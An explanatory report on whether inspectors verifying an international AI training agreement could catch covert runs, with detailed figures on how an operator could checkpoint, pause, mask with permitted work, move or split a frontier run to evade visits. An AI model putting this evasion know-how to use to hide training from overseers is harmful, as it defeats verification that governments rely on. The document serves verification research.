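# Can On-Site Inspections Catch an AI Training Run That Can Be Paused or Moved?

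## What inspectors look for in a data center, and why a pause matters

An on-site inspection is a visit by outside observers to a place where someone might be breaking an agreement. Under arms control treaties, inspectors have for decades counted missiles, checked the seals on nuclear material and walked through chemical plants. Some researchers now propose similar inspections to check compliance with an agreement that would limit how large an AI model anyone may train, or halt such training altogether. As of December 2026, no such inspection regime exists for AI. The United States and China have agreed to a dialogue on AI, but the industry analyst Paul Triolo does not expect it to be about arms control, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

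Unlike a missile, an AI training run is an activity, so the operator of a data center can stop it before inspectors arrive and resume it after they leave. Whether an inspection can still catch the training depends mostly on which traces remain after the chips stop.

### What a training run is

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists data, algorithms, and compute (the hardware that does the calculating) as the three main ingredients of an AI model. A *training run* is the computation that produces or improves a model, and it takes weeks or months on many chips. The chips work through the data in batches, and after each batch the program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, so that its next predictions are slightly better. Each chip handles a share of the job and constantly exchanges results with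 the others, so developers usually pack the chips close together and join them with very fast links. Using a finished model to do work is *inference*, which can run on the same chips.

A frontier training run is one of the largest of its time. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, want states to oversee computation that uses thousands of AI chips for multiple months. The research group Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also sees economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months, a length the trend would reach around 2027. Training sites are growing too. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, forecast in 2025 that frontier training would need 5-gigawatt data centers in 2028. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10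 megawatts can power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that ratio, 5 gigawatts would power about five million.

Proposed agreements often set their limit in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model. That total is a simple product:

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak in use × seconds of running time

The calculation includes *share of the peak* because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes 40 percent. At that rate, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days of training. The calculation counts only the time the chips spend working, so if the operator stops everything for three days and then resumes, the total is the same and the model is finished three days late.

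A training run can be paused by saving a *checkpoint*, a copy of everything needed to resume the run where it stopped. It holds the model's current parameters, the running statistics that the training program uses to decide the next adjustment, and a record of how far the run has got through its data. Developers save checkpoints routinely, whether or not they are cheating, because something often breaks in a cluster of thousands of chips and they would otherwise have to start again from the beginning. An operator who wants to hide a run therefore needs no special equipment to pause it. How much each pause delays the run depends on the size of the files and how long a restart takes.

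### Kinds of visit, and the inspectors' clock

A *scheduled inspection* is a visit whose date the operator knows well in advance. A *random inspection* happens at a time and place chosen by lot, so the operator cannot predict them. A *challenge inspection* is a visit that one party demands to any site where it suspects non-compliance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) discusses periodic visits and challenge inspections for data centers, the latter modeled on those of the international chemical weapons inspectorate. It also discusses continuous monitoring, in which inspectors are always present at a facility, as the START I nuclear treaty provided for at certain sites.

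For a run that can be paused, the important difference between these visits is how much warning they give. The *notice period* is the time between telling the inspected party which site inspectors will visit and the inspectors' arrival. Inspectors may still have to wait after they arrive, so the *access delay* runs from that same notification until they can examine what they came to see. *Detection time* runs from the start of a violation until the other side knows of it.

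Suppose an operator starts a covert run, one that breaks an agreement and is hidden from the other parties, on March 1. The operator is notified of an inspection on May 1. The inspectors arrive 24 hours later and spend another six hours at the gate negotiating what they may see. The notice period is 24 hours, and the access delay is 30 hours, which the operator can use to save a checkpoint, stop the run and clean up. If the inspectors find anything, the detection time is a little over two months. With a scheduled inspection, the operator would have had weeks to prepare.

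Hosts have legitimate reasons to delay inspectors at the gate, since a data center may contain trade or military secrets. An agreement can allow for *managed access*, which is negotiated entry that lets the host shield secrets unrelated to the inspection. Wasil and colleagues imagine inspectors with enough access to verify that no unauthorized run is under way, but not enough to see exactly what tasks the chips perform. The range of access that meets both conditions is narrow. Obstruction by itself is also weak evidence of a violation. Harack and colleagues recall that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations inspectors because he feared they would expose how the regime protected itself.

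### Lasting and passing evidence

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) says that an inspector standing in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations without an array of tools. The same chips in the same cabinets can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. Harack and colleagues attribute this to the hardware being general-purpose, so knowing a data center's size and equipment doesn't show how it is being used.

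The number of chips in a data center, the wiring between them and the state of a seal on a cabinet are lasting evidence, which stays the same before and after a visit. What the chips are computing is passing evidence, which exists only during the activity unless something records it. A pause erases any passing evidence that wasn't recorded but leaves lasting evidence unchanged.

Wasil and colleagues list seven things inspectors might check in a data center. The table sorts them by how pausing a run affects them, with an extra row at the end for live readings.

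| What inspectors check | What it can show | After a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifiers | Whether the chips match the declared inventory | Unchanged |
| Total computing power | The fastest pace at which the site could train | Unchanged |
| Chip models | Whether the site uses only approved types | Unchanged |
| Hardware integrity | Whether someone has tampered with a chip | Unchanged |
| Security measures | Whether required protections are in place | Unchanged |
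| Records and transcripts of training | What the operator wrote down about its runs | Survive if the operator kept them honestly |
| Chip activity logs | What the chips did, and when | Survive if the operator cannot alter them |
| Live readings of memory, traffic or power | What the chips are doing now | Gone |

Inspectors can use the upper rows to limit estimates of what a site could do, but not to determine what it did. Wasil and colleagues find a "suggestive precedent" for data center visits in New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, because its inspectors counted and verified specific hardware. The treaty is a good precedent for counting chips but offers little help with the lower rows, because a warhead, unlike a training run, can't be saved to disk and loaded again later.

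The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, its location and its allocation to training or inference as things that can be verified today or in the near future. Evidence of amount and location is lasting, but evidence of allocation is short-lived, so a visit alone gives much weaker grounds for believing a declaration about it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a way to avoid this problem. Remote monitoring would track the computation, and inspectors would examine randomly chosen chips or racks only to check whether anyone had tampered with that monitoring, so visits would rely only on lasting evidence.

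Harack and colleagues describe an older, underlying problem, which they call the asymmetric burden of proof. A state can show that it has something by producing it, but it needs a lot of varied evidence to show that it doesn't have something or didn't do something last month. One remedy they suggest relies on compute being finite. The more of it a state can account for, the less remains for anything forbidden. In the example above, if the operator could prove that permitted work filled 95 percent of the site's capacity over the 100 days, a covert run could have used at most 5 percent, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. But that proof has to cover all 100 days, and an inspector who visits for one day can vouch only for that day.

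### Three places to hide a run

An operator may hide a training run at a *declared site*, a data center that a party has reported under the agreement, by failing to account for some of the chips' working time. It may also use an undeclared site, or declare a lawful job and train a forbidden model on the same chips. Baker and colleagues divide verification into three similar tasks: checking that declared work is what the operator claims, that the use of known data centers is fully accounted for, and that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

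A pause is most useful to a cheater at a declared site. Every chip there is legal, the inventory matches, and the seals are intact, so the only violation is how the chips are used. If the cheater stops that use before a visit, inspectors will find a data center in good order. Random inspections suit declared sites because inspectors have a list of them to choose from.

If the agreement requires parties to report their chips, unreported chips at an undeclared site are themselves the violation. Pausing the run leaves thousands of them in the building along with their cooling equipment, and removing all that before inspectors get access is much harder than saving the run to a file. The inspectors' problem is finding the site, since a challenge inspection needs an address. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, looking only for large and visible facilities, located the sites that house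 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but not necessarily to a building, and hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that satellites reliably spot facilities above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. They expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks.

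A run that shares its chips with permitted work may not need to stop for a visit. If it does stop, the lawful job can take over its share of the machines, so the data center stays busy. Harack and colleagues consider an operator who splits a large project into a thousand small workloads, each too small to attract attention. They think testing a random sample of small workloads would be enough to catch a major attempt, and the arithmetic supports this. If a checker examines one workload in a hundred, the chance that all thousand pieces escape is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. That figure assumes the checker can recognize a piece of a forbidden run, which is harder than taking the sample.

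How hard it is to catch a violation depends on what the agreement permits. If it allows only inference, any training on the shared chips is a violation. If it allows training up to some limit, inspectors have to determine whether training exceeds that limit. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, says that checking training against a limit is arguably more technically demanding, but warns against relying entirely on inference-only verification because agreed limits would let some training continue.

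### Do inspectors need chips that keep logs?

Wasil and colleagues survey ten verification methods, including data center inspections. Five need no permission from the suspected state: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three need access: inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The other two, tracking chips' locations and having chips automatically report forbidden uses, need rules about how manufacturers build the hardware. Wasil and colleagues also describe ways to evade each method. A state might put a data center underground and pump the heat into a lake, buy chips through shell companies, or spoof a chip's location. They recommend combining methods so that the strengths of some make up for the weaknesses of others.

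The paper lists two ways to evade data center inspections: concealing unauthorized hardware and doctoring logs. It doesn't list pausing the run, which takes less effort than either. A note to the paper's overview diagram comes close to the problem, saying that some requirement for chips with activity logs will probably be necessary for inspections to detect unauthorized training runs. Such logs preserve evidence of earlier computation, such as last week's. Without them, inspectors can check what hardware a site has but can learn little about past training.

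Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly agrees that inspectors need a record of past computation, but no longer assumes that the chip must keep it. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data center computation as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort, much of it spent on building and installing special hardware. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on hardware: features inside the chip, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Versions of the taps and sensors could be fitted to existing machines, but all three layers will likely be open to circumvention until much more research is done. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence, which could start with little preparation but whose effectiveness is unclear. Interviews, unlike the hardware, can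 reveal a job while the chips are idle, because an engineer who ran it last week still knows about it.

Who keeps the record also matters. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, conclude that a database in which each company logs all its own workloads is not robust enough on its own to verify a slowdown. They think further measures could reduce the error to about 6 percent, even if a company tries to cheat. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that the operator commit to the contents of the evidence and then store it, so that a verifier can later demand a random part for examination in a secure environment. Under that design, pausing the run on the day of the visit would gain the operator nothing, provided the taps that collect the evidence had captured the run.

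AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* takes the most optimistic view of human inspectors, comparing hiding an unapproved run from them to getting a plane off a runway unseen by air-traffic control. But these inspectors would work alongside the staff, question them, and also have digital information from the company. They resemble air-traffic controllers because they are always there, so the company could not hide a run by pausing it until they left. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) draw a similar design from the history of arms control, with continuous monitoring as the main layer and on-site inspection reserved for anomalies. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also calls for continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared sites.

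None of the technical verification mechanisms is ready. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) say in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need further research and testing. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that if states agreed to halt training now, they would probably have to switch data centers off and check on them with inspectors and satellites. That would make the inspectors' job simpler, since any running chip would be suspect. But they could still miss a paused training run, because the operator could switch the power off for a visit and back on that evening. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore want continuous verification that switched-off hardware stays off.

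## How fast a training run can be stopped and restarted

Large training runs frequently stop and restart, mostly because of faults, and several developers have published how often this happens and how long it takes. A cheater could use the same software to pause and restart a run. This should, if anything, be easier than recovering from a fault, because the stop is planned and the machines are working.

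### Interruptions in real runs

Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters released in 2024, on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the work, covers 54 days of that training, during which the job stopped 466 times, or about once every 2.8 hours. Staff or automated maintenance caused 47 planned stops, for such things as firmware upgrades or a change to the training data. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Faulty chips accounted for 148, faults in the chips' memory for 72 and software bugs for 54. A single broken chip can stop the whole job because all the chips exchange results at every step. Even so, Meta spent more than 90 percent of the elapsed time on useful training, and automation handled all but three of the stops without significant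 intervention by staff.

Newer systems waste less time at similar scales. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, the software that manages training at the Chinese company behind TikTok. With it, ByteDance kept a three-month job on 9,600 chips productive for up to 97 percent of the time. Over three months, engineers across the company deliberately stopped jobs 9,582 times to change code or data, and these stops made up 17.3 percent of all recorded incidents. An inspector would therefore learn very little from a log entry showing that someone stopped a run by hand.

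Google avoids stopping the whole job by dividing the chips into groups called slices. When one slice fails, the others continue without it. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that model, dropping the failed slice takes tens of seconds, while waiting for healthy replacements would take ten minutes or more. Training continues on the remaining slices at about 97 percent of normal speed until replacements are ready. Hardware failures interrupted the model's training run several times an hour, yet the chips spent 93.4 percent of the time computing.

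The old method of restarting the whole cluster after each failure becomes impractical at the largest scale. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs suffers a failure every 18 minutes. If each full restart takes 10 minutes, only 44 percent of the time is left for training. At Meta, they split the cluster into replicas, each of which holds a complete copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data, so that a fault stops only one replica. In a test with 98,000 chips and 12 replicas, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3, which by their calculation raises the share of time spent training to 80 percent.

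The AI company Reflection did less well than Google and ByteDance when it trained its 501-billion-parameter Beam model on 6,144 chips in 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records 103 recoveries in 21.9 days. Only 77 percent of the time went into work that survived into the final model, but this rose to 92.3 percent in the last 3.4 days, after Reflection had fixed a backlog of problems. A cheater without Google's or ByteDance's experience should probably expect a similar record. Even so, Beam's typical restart took under ten minutes to reach its first new training step.

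### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint consists almost entirely of the model's parameters and the state of the *optimizer*, the part of the program that adjusts them. The chips usually hold each parameter as a 2-byte number. To make steadier adjustments, the common Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for each parameter. Each average takes 4 bytes, as does a more precise copy of the parameter. The record of the run's position in its data is tiny, and Meta's engineers write it to a file at every step so that the model trains on each batch exactly once.

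The size follows from adding up the bytes:

2 (parameter) + 4 (precise copy) + 4 + 4 (two averages) = 14 bytes per parameter

Wan and colleagues' rule of thumb, that Adam needs six times as much memory as the parameters, also gives 14 bytes per parameter. At that rate, a checkpoint would take about 5.7 terabytes for Llama 3 405B and about 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. Actual sizes vary because developers store the values in a checkpoint in different formats. The infrastructure company Lablup measured 1,295 gigabytes per checkpoint, or 12.7 bytes per parameter, for Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters (*From Detection to Recovery*, 2026). A 14-terabyte checkpoint fits on one large hard drive, and an operator could also send it to another site.

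Someone who pauses a run and resumes it from a full checkpoint loses time, but the model is no worse. *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026) compares uninterrupted training of GPT-2, a small older language model, with training that stopped for planned gaps and resumed from full checkpoints, and the results were exactly equal. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, but the training of Llama 3, which was interrupted 466 times, is consistent with this. Losing the optimizer state does cause harm, however. When the experimenters assumed that it could not be saved, a method for reconstructing part of it undid only about 21 percent of the harm, and not reliably. A cheater who kept only the parameters, which take up a seventh of the space of a full checkpoint, would set the run back.

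### Saving without stopping, and how often

In the simplest scheme, every chip waits while the cluster writes the checkpoint to disk. With an *asynchronous* checkpoint, the chips wait only while each server copies their state into its own ordinary memory. They then resume training while the server writes the copy to disk in the background. An *in-memory* checkpoint keeps the copy in the server's memory and puts a second one in another server's memory, in case the first server fails. For a model with 256 billion parameters on 16,384 chips, Wan and colleagues found that a conventional save held up training for about 13 seconds. A ByteRobust save held it up for 0.02 seconds, so ByteDance can save after every step and lose less than 0.9 percent of its training speed.

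Ordinary server memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and another job may need the space, so an operator expecting an inspection would still want a copy on disk. Saving one takes seconds or minutes. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a system that the Chinese lab DeepSeek used to write more than 10 gigabytes a second from each server. At that rate, a thousand servers sharing a 14-terabyte checkpoint would finish in under two seconds if the storage could keep up. Lablup's storage took in about 40 gigabytes a second during saves, and at that speed the same checkpoint would take about six minutes.

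An unexpected failure destroys all the work since the last save. Failures can come at any point between two saves, so the average loss is half the interval. Lablup mostly saved every 2.23 hours, and it lost an average of 0.98 hours of work in each of 23 abnormal stops, close to the expected 1.1. In some of these stops, operators halted the run themselves shortly after a save and lost only three to six minutes, while some unexpected failures destroyed two or three hours of work. An operator who has received notice of an inspection can stop the run just after a save and lose minutes at most.

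Saving too rarely wastes work when something fails, and saving too often wastes time on saving. Suppose each save takes δ, the interval between saves is T, and failures come on average every M. The share of time lost is then roughly

δ/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the cost of saving and the second the cost of repeating lost work. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the Young–Daly formula:

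T = √(2δM)

Lablup estimated 18 seconds per save and 56.2 hours between failures, so the best interval between saves was about 45 minutes. It saved roughly every 134 minutes and lost 2.2 percent of its time, compared with about 1.3 percent at the best interval. The formula for the best interval assumes that failures arrive at random and that a save is short compared with the time between failures.

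Larger clusters fail more often, so the best interval between saves is shorter. With the same 18-second save and a failure every 18 minutes, the best interval would be a little over three minutes. The biggest runs, which the parties to an agreement would most want to limit, therefore have the strongest ordinary reasons to be ready to stop at any moment. Meta, however, can wait 100 steps, or about 33 minutes, between writes to permanent storage, because a recovering replica normally copies the latest state straight from a healthy one.

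### The steps of a restart

Salpekar and colleagues timed the stages of a restart on clusters of up to 98,000 chips. They could run only a few tests at that size, so their figures are noisy. The table also includes Lablup's measurements of loading and Reflection's measurements of the return to full speed.

| Step | What happens | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding machines | A scheduler assigns healthy servers to the job | Up to 5 minutes, or much less if spare servers are standing by |
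| Connecting the chips | The chips open their links to one another | 17 seconds with 16,000 chips, about 200 with 98,000 |
| Loading | Servers start the software and read the checkpoint and data | Little change with scale at Meta; 33 minutes on average at Lablup |
| First training step | The program prepares data and compiles code | Several minutes, against about 20 seconds for a normal step |
| Regaining speed | The chips work, but below their usual rate | 34 minutes to reach 90 percent, 50 minutes to reach 95 percent |

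The first four steps took Meta about 10 minutes in all. Reflection's median was 9.7 minutes, with 5.5 spent noticing the failure, closing down the old job and finding machines, and 4.2 spent starting the training program. Reflection estimates that a typical restart loses roughly an hour, including the slow climb back to full speed. Lablup needed 33 minutes for loading on a cluster of only 504 chips, which suggests that a cheater's storage system could matter more than the size of its cluster.

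A job that keeps its machines restarts fastest. On 16,384 chips, ByteRobust needed 65 seconds to resume after a planned code change, while a job that gave up its machines and queued for them again needed 768 seconds, or about 13 minutes. A cheater who had lent the chips to another job would probably need closer to 13 minutes.

Restarts can also fail. In 19 of Reflection's attempts, the job crashed again before it regained full speed. At Lablup, only 4 of 12 series of automatic retries got the training going again. These attempts followed faults, and some used machines that were still faulty, so restarts after a planned pause would probably fail less often. Still, an operator who pauses a huge run can't be certain that it will be running again within an hour.

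### Reinforcement learning has more to save

Most of these figures come from *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then improve the model with *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts tasks such as fixing code, a checker scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. This second stage can now be bigger than the first. Reflection used about 10,500 chips for about four weeks of reinforcement learning.

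A pause interrupts many of these attempts partway through. Often the model is also using a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer where it can edit files and run code. *Laminar* (2025), a paper on training software, reports that a single attempt can take hours and that a machine failure in existing systems destroys all the unfinished work on that machine. The software in *Belayer* (2026) therefore saves a sandbox's files and the state of its running programs between two of the model's actions. *RLAX* (2025) describes a system that also records the state of its random-number generators and how far the run has got through its list of tasks, so after a restart it picks the same tasks as an uninterrupted run would have.

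*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek resumes unfinished attempts after an interruption. DeepSeek logs every *token*, a word or piece of a word, as soon as the model produces it. During a pause it also saves the chips' intermediate calculations on the text so far, so that the model can later continue from where it stopped. A separate log records every command in each sandbox with its result, so a restarted job can read the old results instead of running the commands again. Restarting the attempts from scratch would distort the training, because short answers are more likely than long ones to finish before an interruption. Short answers would be overrepresented, and the model would learn to write shorter answers.

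Developers save checkpoints more often during reinforcement learning (RL) post-training than during pretraining. Pretraining jobs typically save every tens or hundreds of steps, but *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) recommends saving after every step, because generating the model's attempts at tasks takes most of the time and repeating that work would take a lot of compute.

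All this complicates the pause but doesn't slow it much. A cheater whose software lacked these features could still discard the unfinished attempts, perhaps losing some hours of work and introducing a slight bias. Reflection lost about 7 percent of the groups of attempts in a batch when a fault took down several racks during one of its runs, and it considered that acceptable. The sandboxes could be harder to hide. DeepSeek leaves them in place when it pauses a job, and one of its sandbox clusters manages hundreds of thousands at once. An operator expecting inspectors would also have to save them to disk and clear them away.

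### Stopping within the notice period

Suppose an operator allows 30 minutes to save a checkpoint, stop the covert run and start a permitted job on the same chips. A slow save takes about six minutes and starting a new job takes about ten, so 30 minutes is generous. The table shows how long the covert run could continue after the operator learns which site the inspectors will visit.

| Notice period | Covert run continues for | Share of the notice needed to stop |
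|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1.5 hours | 25 percent |
| 24 hours | 23.5 hours | 2 percent |
| 120 hours | 119.5 hours | 0.4 percent |

Cutting the notice from five days to two hours would reduce the training that can take place before the visit, though the operator could still pause in time. The reduction matters most near the end of a run. With five days' notice, a run with four days left could finish before the inspectors arrived. Shorter notice also leaves the operator less time to clean up logs or remove equipment, both of which take longer than pausing.

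To catch the run in progress by surprise alone, inspectors would need to reach the machines within minutes of the first warning. Even that might fail, because an operator could kill the job in the time it takes inspectors to walk from the front gate to the server hall. Killing it without saving would lose only the work since the last checkpoint, which would average about 17 minutes at Meta's interval and a single step with ByteRobust.

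### Filling the chips with permitted work

Idle chips might arouse suspicion, so the operator would do better to give them a lawful job before the inspectors enter. Data centers routinely make such switches. DeepSeek's scheduler lets urgent jobs take over machines, so "any running task may be preempted at any time." *BootSeer* (2025), a study of how training jobs start up, lists the arrival of a higher-priority job among the normal reasons for ending a training job. Reflection interrupted its own main run to use the Beam cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of the 21.9 days, then resumed training. That is about 41 hours, more than enough to cover a one-day visit.

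After the switch, a visitor would see the same racks and the same busy chips, running a job that the agreement allows. If the operator had declared that the site answers customers' questions, the declaration would be true during the inspection. With reinforcement learning, the switch changes even less. Reflection used between 3.9 and 5.4 chips to generate attempts, which is inference, for every chip that adjusted Beam's parameters. Around four-fifths of the chips in such a run are therefore already doing work that an inference-only agreement would permit. The job schedule would look normal too, since interruptions several times a day are common. A power record kept by someone trustworthy might show when the switch happened.

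The operator needs enough lawful work to fill the machines. A company with millions of customers could redirect their requests from its other sites, or keep a backlog of less urgent jobs ready. A secret military project with no customers would find this harder, but it could run a permitted model on made-up requests. An inspector would need to examine the requests to tell them from real ones.

An inspection would mainly delay the covert run. A 24-hour visit would set it back about 25 hours, counting Reflection's figure of one hour for the restart, which is about 1 percent of a 100-day run. Repeated visits would add to the delay. On 100,000 chips, 25 hours is 2.5 million chip-hours, but the operator would spend 2.4 million of those on work it may be able to sell and waste at most the remaining 100,000.

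Some operators could avoid pausing the whole run. Meta's 12 replicas occupied four data center buildings. If each building held three, the operator could stop training in the building being inspected and continue in the others at about three-quarters of full speed. Salpekar and colleagues tested a similar loss of replicas on 256 chips to find out whether failures harm the finished model. They removed up to three replicas at a time for as long as 4,000 steps, which would be about 22 hours at the pace of Meta's large cluster. Training fluctuated more for a while, but the model ended up about as good as one trained without interruption.

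## Moving a training run or spreading it over several sites

An operator who expects inspectors at one building may be able to continue a covert run elsewhere. The operator could send the checkpoint to another cluster and resume there, plan from the start to train at several sites in turn, or train at many small sites at once. The first option requires a second large cluster, and the last requires software that tolerates slow connections.

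### Sending the checkpoint to another cluster

A checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model takes up about 14 terabytes, or 112 trillion bits. Dividing that by the connection's speed gives the shortest possible transfer time.

| Speed of the connection | Time to send 14 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | 5 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 3 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 31 hours |
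| 100 megabits per second | 13 days |

Connections of 400 gigabits per second or more are standard inside modern data centers, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Lines between data centers are often slower. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of a new training method, describes 2 to 5 gigabits per second as fairly easy to achieve with existing lines. At those speeds, the transfer would take 6 to 16 hours, which fits within a 24-hour notice period.

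With two hours' notice, the operator would need about 16 gigabits per second to move the run, unless it had already sent copies to the other site. Over a 10-gigabit line, it could send a new copy about every three hours, so the latest complete copy there would never be much more than six hours old. The operator can send the training data months earlier.

Finding other machines to move the run to is much harder. Rahman prices an H100 chip at $25,000 and roughly doubles that to cover servers and networking, so a standby cluster of 100,000 chips, left idle until an inspection, would cost about $5 billion. If the cluster is at an undeclared site, the operator also has to hide it, and would do better to train there from the start.

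The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* uses about 5 percent as an example of how much of its computing capacity a state could hide. In a country with two million AI chips, that would be 100,000 chips. The 5 percent figure is a guess. According to the essay, past intelligence estimates of covert assets such as tanks and warheads had a median error of 15 percent, but compute will probably be easier to count than missiles.

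A more practical standby is another declared site whose permitted work can wait. Companies with several data centers already want to use spare machines at any of their sites. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a scheduler that lets Marin, an open research project, use computing power anywhere in the world. Douillard says Google's method "can tap any unused compute wherever it sits."

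Smaller runs need much less. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that in August 2026, Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters on 11 cabinets of 72 Nvidia chips each. The run should take about three months and 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the 10²⁴ limit in a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By Rahman's figures, the 11 cabinets have the computing power of about 1,800 H100s. A standby cluster for a run like this could fit in one room. Even with H100s, it would need only about 2 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts above which satellites reliably spot a data center.

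For a short visit, though, moving a run saves little time compared with pausing it. Pausing for a 24-hour inspection delays the run by about 25 hours. Moving it to a second cluster over a 10-gigabit line would delay it by about four hours, three for the transfer and one for the restart, saving the operator about 21 hours. Moving makes more sense if inspectors stay for weeks or leave monitoring equipment behind.

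### Fitting the run onto different machines

The second cluster will rarely have the same number of chips as the first. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers divide it among several, and a checkpoint normally reflects that division. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the main methods. *Data parallelism* gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a share of each batch. *Pipeline parallelism* places successive layers of the model on different chips, and *tensor parallelism* splits the calculations within a layer between chips. To train Llama 3 405B, Meta combined all three and also split long texts between chips.

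Each chip saves the part of the model it holds in its own file. Suppose a layer contains a table with 16,000 rows, which the first cluster splits among eight chips, 2,000 rows to a chip. If the second cluster splits it among four chips, each chip reads two of the old files to get its 4,000 rows. An index in the checkpoint records which rows are in which file, and the loading software uses it to assemble the new pieces. The optimizer's running averages are split the same way.

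The second cluster needs enough memory for at least one copy of the model and its optimizer state. For a trillion parameters, these take up 14 terabytes, which would fit on 175 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, though training needs extra memory for intermediate results. A cluster much smaller than the first could therefore continue the run, but slowly. Training speed is roughly proportional to the number of chips, so 1,000 chips would train at about 1 percent of the speed of 100,000.

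With fewer copies of the model running, each copy has to process more data per step, or the batches become smaller. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of smaller batches in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* by simulating failures that repeatedly removed groups of chips while a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. With conventional training, the finished model averaged 69.7 percent on text tests at the highest failure rate, compared with 70.1 percent without failures. Temporarily losing chips did little harm, as in Meta's test with missing replicas.

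The type of chip also affects how easily a run can be moved. Douillard reports that Google trained a model on two generations of its own chips at once, with no loss of quality. Switching between manufacturers would be harder. Any chip can load the parameters, since they are only numbers, but the training program may need to be rewritten and retuned, and an operator would have to do that long before inspectors arrived.

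### Inspecting every large site at once

If inspectors visit sites one at a time, an operator can move a covert run out of a building before they arrive and move it back after they leave. Inspectors can prevent moves between declared sites by visiting every large site at once. All the operators would have to receive notice at the same moment, and every team would have to stay at its site until the last inspection was over, since an operator could otherwise restart the run in the first building inspectors left.

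A simultaneous count would also prevent an operator from showing the same servers at two sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that states could immediately start physical inspections to locate chips, provided they had access to the data centers.

Inspecting a training run spread over many sites would take many visits and inspectors. Rahman cites a design for a network of 23 large data centers, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable, that could train a single model. Inspecting all 23 on the same day would take more visits than the 18 that New START allowed in a year. With ten inspectors per site, 230 people would have to travel without giving away the date. Monthly inspections of this one network in one country would add up to 276 visits a year.

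Inspectors could save effort by visiting only the biggest sites. If those held 90 percent of the declared chips, any run that moved would have to fit into the remaining 10 percent. That would badly slow a frontier run but might not affect a smaller one.

Even a complete round of simultaneous inspections wouldn't catch a paused run, because it wouldn't produce evidence that the run existed. It would, however, make the 25-hour delay unavoidable for a run at declared sites.

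### Training in turn at several sites

An operator could also plan the moves in advance. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, study developers who divide or disguise a job to avoid regulation. They call this *compute structuring*, after the practice of breaking a large bank transaction into small ones that the bank doesn't have to report. In its simplest form, the developer starts training through one cloud account, then continues from a checkpoint through another account or provider. If the law requires a report at 10²⁶ operations, ten jobs of 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations would each stay below the threshold but together exceed it by 50%.

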